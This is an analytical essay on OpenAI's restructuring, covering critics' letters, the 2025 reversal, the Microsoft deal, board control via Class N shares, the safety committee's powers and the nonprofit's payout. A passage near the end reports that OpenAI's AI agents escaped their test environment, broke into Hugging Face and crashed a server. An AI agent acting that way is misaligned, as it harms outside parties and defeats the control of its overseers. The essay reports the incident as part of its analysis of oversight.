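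In their brief, the twelve former employees said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control as a recruiting tool, especially with people worried about safety, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because of it. They also cited the charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. They argued that a company answerable to shareholders could not credibly make that promise because its owners would want it to race ahead.

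Recollections of what recruiters said are good evidence of why people joined, but less useful for deciding whether Musk's donations created a trust. About three weeks later, Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her. In May, OpenAI's own lawyers quoted the brief to Bonta as support for the 2019 structure, which the former employees had called a "fundamental safeguard."

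### The argument that no payment was enough

The third objection came in a letter sent to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April and published on 23 April. Its main authors were Page Hedley, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Three Nobel laureates signed it: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Hinton said he was glad of an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk" to hold OpenAI to its mission.

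Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees among the signatories, but the list in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) has ten. She named all of them except Hedley, the first to sign. An AP story in Newsday gave the correct number, with "Hedley and nine other ex-OpenAI workers." Five of the ten had also joined the court brief, so 17 former employees signed the letter, joined the brief or did both.

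The letter's signatories argued that building AGI is only a means to the nonprofit's stated purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Brockman had said as much in 2019: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it." This is also the natural reading of the certificate of incorporation as OpenAI amended it in 2020, although the 2015 version referred to funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. OpenAI can reply that, according to its charter, it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence, and that a lab that runs out of money will not stay there. The signatories answered that staying at the cutting edge helps humanity only if OpenAI is a safer builder of AGI than its rivals, and they doubted that it was. Part of their evidence was a May 2024 Fortune report by Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% of its computing power it had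 promised to a safety team.

The letter also discusses the directors' duties under *Oberly*, which holds that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets" and no power to do something that clearly threatens those goals. OpenAI's directors could therefore give up control only if doing so served the mission. The signatories argued that no price could meet that test, because no sum of money would buy the same influence over AGI. They imagined a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. As precedent, they cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about a charitable trust that wanted to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company, though courts in California and Delaware need not follow that decision.

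The letter's "no price" claim is probably too strong. Lovely, who was sympathetic to the letter, suggested that an independent body with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding AI safeguards might do more good than one that controlled a single company, which rivals could overtake. But OpenAI was offering nothing like that, and its December plan named no payment for control. The signatories had a strong case against that plan, whether or not their general principle holds.

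Their last argument concerned the powers of the two attorneys general they were writing to. At the time, the attorneys general could act if OpenAI's leaders neglected its charitable purpose. Under the plan, the PBC's directors would make the decisions about AGI, and Delaware's statute lets only shareholders sue over those decisions. Goldman's summary, that the plan would strip the states of their current oversight power, goes slightly too far, since they would have lost their authority over the business but still supervised the nonprofit and its shares.

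The signatories listed six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure. They said with certainty that the plan would end two of them, the priority of mission over profit and the leaders' duty to the public, which the states could enforce. They were unsure about the other four, including the profit cap and the promise to assist a safer rival, because OpenAI had not published enough information.

OpenAI told Fortune that its business would be a PBC like xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work," but that, unlike those companies, it would support a nonprofit. After publication, Goldman added a note from the letter's organizers that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic. OpenAI had made the same remark about the court brief twelve days earlier, when it was true of Markov. The comparison also did not address the letter's objection, since neither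 Anthropic nor xAI was giving up control by a charity. In 2019, Brockman had explained that OpenAI did not become a PBC because it needed to write its own rules, including capped returns and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit."

### The reversal of 5 May 2025

Less than two weeks after the letter became public, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which the signatories had opposed. The business would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would hold a large block of its shares. OpenAI (2025) also confirmed that ordinary stock would replace the capped profit rights. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. He said OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might one day need trillions.

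Fortune ran the AP's account the same day. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the same people as its own directors at first. Taylor would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. The story wrongly described the profit cap as a limit on OpenAI's profit.

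Altman conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company," but said the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier argument that it had to remove the nonprofit's control to attract investors. Ten days later, its lawyers complained to Bonta about the capped rights rather than nonprofit control, saying that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them traditional equity.

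Altman and Taylor said the board made its decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Bonta's office told the AP that the matter was "ongoing" and that it was still in conversation with OpenAI, while Jennings's office did not immediately respond. The public record doesn't show what either attorney general demanded, but they probably had a large influence. They could have taken OpenAI to court as SoftBank's deadline approached, and OpenAI repeated its account of the talks in its letter to Bonta, who was in a position to know if it was false.

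### Why the critics were not satisfied

Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, showed on 20 June that criticism continued after the reversal. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, had compiled "The OpenAI Files" from documents and press reports, and Nolan noted that much of the material was already public. She focused on Altman and recalled that his former colleagues Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever had each questioned whether he should lead the company to AGI. OpenAI did not respond to her.

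The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also warned that the restructuring could still end the profit cap, weaken the duty to put the public first, and move day-to-day control from the nonprofit's board to a company with duties to shareholders. Nolan mentioned these complaints only in general terms. The Tech Oversight Project was hardly neutral, since it had signed the April letter, but OpenAI itself had confirmed the first point.

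The other two depend on what "control" means. OpenAI told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. These powers are substantial, and Taylor called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the old one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same letter that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the existing business had to put the mission first. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who balanced the two badly, but it could not change their legal duty while they served.

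Whitmer made this objection in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. He welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit had at the time. SoftBank's finance chief also seemed to see little difference between the two plans and told investors that "nothing has really changed."

The California coalition had even less reason to be pleased, because it had asked for the charitable assets to be moved out of OpenAI and the new plan kept them there. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, again called on OpenAI to transfer the assets to an independent public trust, "completely separate from any for-profit interests," in a statement quoted in the foundation's *News Round-Up*.

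## The structure adopted in October 2025 and its safeguards for safety

In May 2025, on the day OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, Oreskovic wrote that the company might only have exchanged one problem for another, because a charity would still control a business that had to make money. He expected the conflict to "fester until the next crisis." He asked whether the nonprofit could control the business day to day, whether its philanthropic advisers would have a veto, and whether new investors could dilute its control. Nobody could answer these questions yet because OpenAI had not agreed terms with Microsoft or the attorneys general.

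The final deal gave a committee of the nonprofit's board a veto on safety grounds. The advisers had no veto, and were never likely to get one over products, because OpenAI had asked them only about its charitable work. They recommended that OpenAI give its nonprofit significantly more resources and consult communities about the effects of AI, according to an AP story that Fortune (2026) ran on 25 March.

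### The agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement before it could restructure. On 12 September, *OpenAI's deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the two companies had signed a nonbinding memorandum but disclosed no shareholdings. Taylor said only that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion and that the mission would always guide safety decisions.

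The terms followed on 28 October. Nolan covered them in a news report for Fortune and at greater length in the Eye on AI piece *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (2025). Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $135 billion. That stake implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company and about $130 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's 26%.

Microsoft kept access through 2032 to OpenAI's technology, including any models that reach AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has achieved AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had already been struggling to meet OpenAI's demand for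 computing, and had gained long-term access to OpenAI's technology in return.

Nolan counted the expert panel as a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely to cut off Microsoft's rights. It was also a loss for the nonprofit, whose board had previously decided whether AGI had been reached. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that Microsoft's old rights excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialize it if that was better for humanity. Microsoft's new rights removed that option.

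### Who chooses the directors

Besides its ordinary shares, the Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's board. New investors can therefore dilute its financial stake without gaining a say in who the directors are. The California Attorney General (2025) set out this arrangement in a memorandum signed with OpenAI and dated 27 October. The memorandum also confirms the rights over a sale or a change of mission that OpenAI had described to Bonta in May, and it bars the PBC from issuing more Class N shares without the Foundation's written approval. Class N goes further than the supervoting shares Oreskovic had asked about, which carry extra votes, because it reserves board appointments for a single shareholder.

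Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the Foundation cannot block a dismissal with its 26%. But the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their 74% to agree, and they could not succeed without Microsoft. Dismissing a director would be easier if the Foundation's stake shrank. Investors could therefore remove a director they thought too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

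The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any amendment that materially weakens the shares. The notice would give the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision.

The greater weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the PBC's board, so they would have to dismiss themselves if the Foundation dismissed that board. California and Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one more director who serves only on its board. California also required annual training for directors who serve on both.

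A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the first year, lists business ties that could affect directors' judgment. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares.

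### Daily control and the exception for safety

On most matters, the PBC's directors and managers make the daily decisions, not the nonprofit. The directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security issues, where they must consider only the mission.

The same condition appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states kept the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit and confirmed that the committee could halt a model's release even if the release was permissible under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions. Kolter may attend every PBC board meeting and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

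These powers are much stronger than anything OpenAI offered in December 2024. In her announcement, Jennings also supports OpenAI's account of its May 2025 reversal, which she says followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

But neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement defines "safety and security," and OpenAI has not published the 2024 document that sets out the committee's authority. The phrase would clearly cover releasing a dangerous model but might not cover lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the states had not explicitly included such lobbying.

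Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers at all. He called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days, which is a good reason to share Weissman's doubts.

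### Fortune's use of "for-profit"

Nolan described a "for-profit recapitalization" in her news report and concluded in her newsletter that OpenAI "finally has its for-profit structure." In both pieces, she also reported that the nonprofit remained in control. The next morning's Fortune Tech newsletter, *At long last, OpenAI has restructured into a for-profit company* (Nusca, 2025), ran a shortened version of Nolan's report that left this out. Someone who read only the shortened version could have thought that OpenAI had carried out its original plan.

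OpenAI's business was already for-profit before the restructuring. The term "for-profit restructuring" fairly describes what investors gained, which was ordinary shares with no profit cap, but it is misleading about who controlled the company.

A later Fortune article made the confusion worse. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control," which confuses its share of the equity with its power over the board. She also wrote that OpenAI had claimed tax-exempt status for the last time. The Foundation is still a public charity, as the UCLA scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

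### What the charity gave up

Nolan briefly reported the critics' objection that money meant for the public would go to investors, founders and employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made the charge more forcefully in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, which put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion.

Whether the nonprofit lost anything depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Mowshowitz cites Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps limited investors to about $272 billion in total. The table compares what the nonprofit would have received above that limit with what a 26% stake would bring.

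| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same at about $368 billion. This comparison is simplified, since Mowshowitz thought Levine's estimate was low, later investments would have raised the total, and new shares will dilute the 26%. Still, it shows that the change leaves the nonprofit with more money if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if it succeeds on the scale its founders hoped for. The caps were meant for the second case, for which Brockman had promised that "all but a fraction is returned to the world."

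Mowshowitz's figure of $250 billion for the nonprofit's loss looks too high for the company's value at the time. If the nonprofit lost that much and kept $130 billion, its old claim must have been worth $380 billion. In a $500 billion company, that leaves only $120 billion for everyone else, and Microsoft alone could have received up to $92 billion. The figure is easier to believe at the $1 trillion valuation he discusses for a stock market listing, because the old claim would have to be worth only about half the company.

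OpenAI replied that the Foundation would also receive a warrant, a right to more shares. The warrant gives the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI said this positioned the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of OpenAI's success. That probably depends on the warrant, since Microsoft's initial stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's. OpenAI's claim does not refute the charge, because the Foundation could be the largest beneficiary and still receive far less than before.

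Outsiders could not settle the dispute because OpenAI had published neither the full terms of the caps nor the warrant's formula. Delaware had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, while Bonta relied on information from OpenAI and the company's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain also objected that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, which could make the Foundation's safety committee more reluctant to delay a model.

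Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors while keeping the caps on old ones. He is probably right about fundraising, but OpenAI also needed a deal with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft leverage to seek better terms. Nolan described those talks as the main obstacle to the restructuring. Mowshowitz was much happier with the terms on control, which he thought were about as good as a conversion to a PBC could offer.

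### Safety staff and the word "safely"

Fortune had reported on doubts about OpenAI's commitment to safety before the restructuring. In May 2024, Kahn reported that OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it promised to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

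The *OpenAI Report Card* lists three more teams OpenAI has dissolved since then: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so the list is weaker evidence of neglect than the broken promise Kahn reported.

In February 2026 Gioino reported that "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, and the filings confirm this. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The 2024 return, which Altman signed three weeks after the restructuring, gives the mission only as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

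Gioino wrote that the word was in every earlier filing, but her list has it only for 2022 and 2023. The older versions have "safe AI technology" instead. The list also contains six wordings, which makes five changes rather than six.

The change matters less than her article suggests. The shorter wording was already OpenAI's usual statement of its mission, and the 2024 return still mentions AI that "safely benefits humanity" when describing the year's work. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who first noticed the change, argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it. That would be a serious problem if the mission were the only standard, but California and Delaware imposed conditions that explicitly cover safety. OpenAI also dropped the phrase about financial return from the filing, which may be more revealing because the company had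 just removed its profit caps.

### The first year

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging in its September review, but noted that the public did not know when or why the committee had acted. Less reassuringly, Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

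In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required." On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the agents did the damage during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have stepped in if it had known about the earlier failures, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation could have asked for more help, because the memorandum requires the PBC to provide the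 staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. The *OpenAI Report Card* incorrectly says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Fortune published a commentary on the structure by Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the restructuring. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) discussed OpenAI's plan to list its shares, for which it had filed confidentially in June. They warned investors that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board, and urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose such risks. They also reported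 that California had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

They were right about the Class N shares, although the Foundation would also lose its votes against removing directors if it sold its ordinary shares. Their warning is hard to reconcile with Weissman's view that the nonprofit's control is illusory, because investors have little to fear from a power that nobody will use. But future directors may be less accommodating than the present ones.

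In September Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying it would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so, with everything happening in safety.

On 9 September OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, which met the states' condition about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested that OpenAI had made it for publicity after the Hugging Face break-in. Whatever the motive, Christiano is well qualified to question OpenAI's safety decisions. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, including two who joined in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

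In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) argues that leading AI companies put financial interests first whatever their legal structure. The delayed models and the postponed listing are only weak evidence against this, since a dangerous release or a badly timed listing could also have cost OpenAI money.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The Foundation started the year with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. If the rights are the warrant, they add roughly 5% of the company to the Foundation's 26%. That would reduce the loss Mowshowitz alleged but not come close to eliminating it.

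The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it held its new stake for only two months of that year. By June 2026 it had awarded the $50 million in community grants that OpenAI had promised, according to figures in Inside Philanthropy (2026). In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is less than 1% of its assets. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5%, or more than $8 billion, but the Foundation is a public charity, so that rule does not apply to it.
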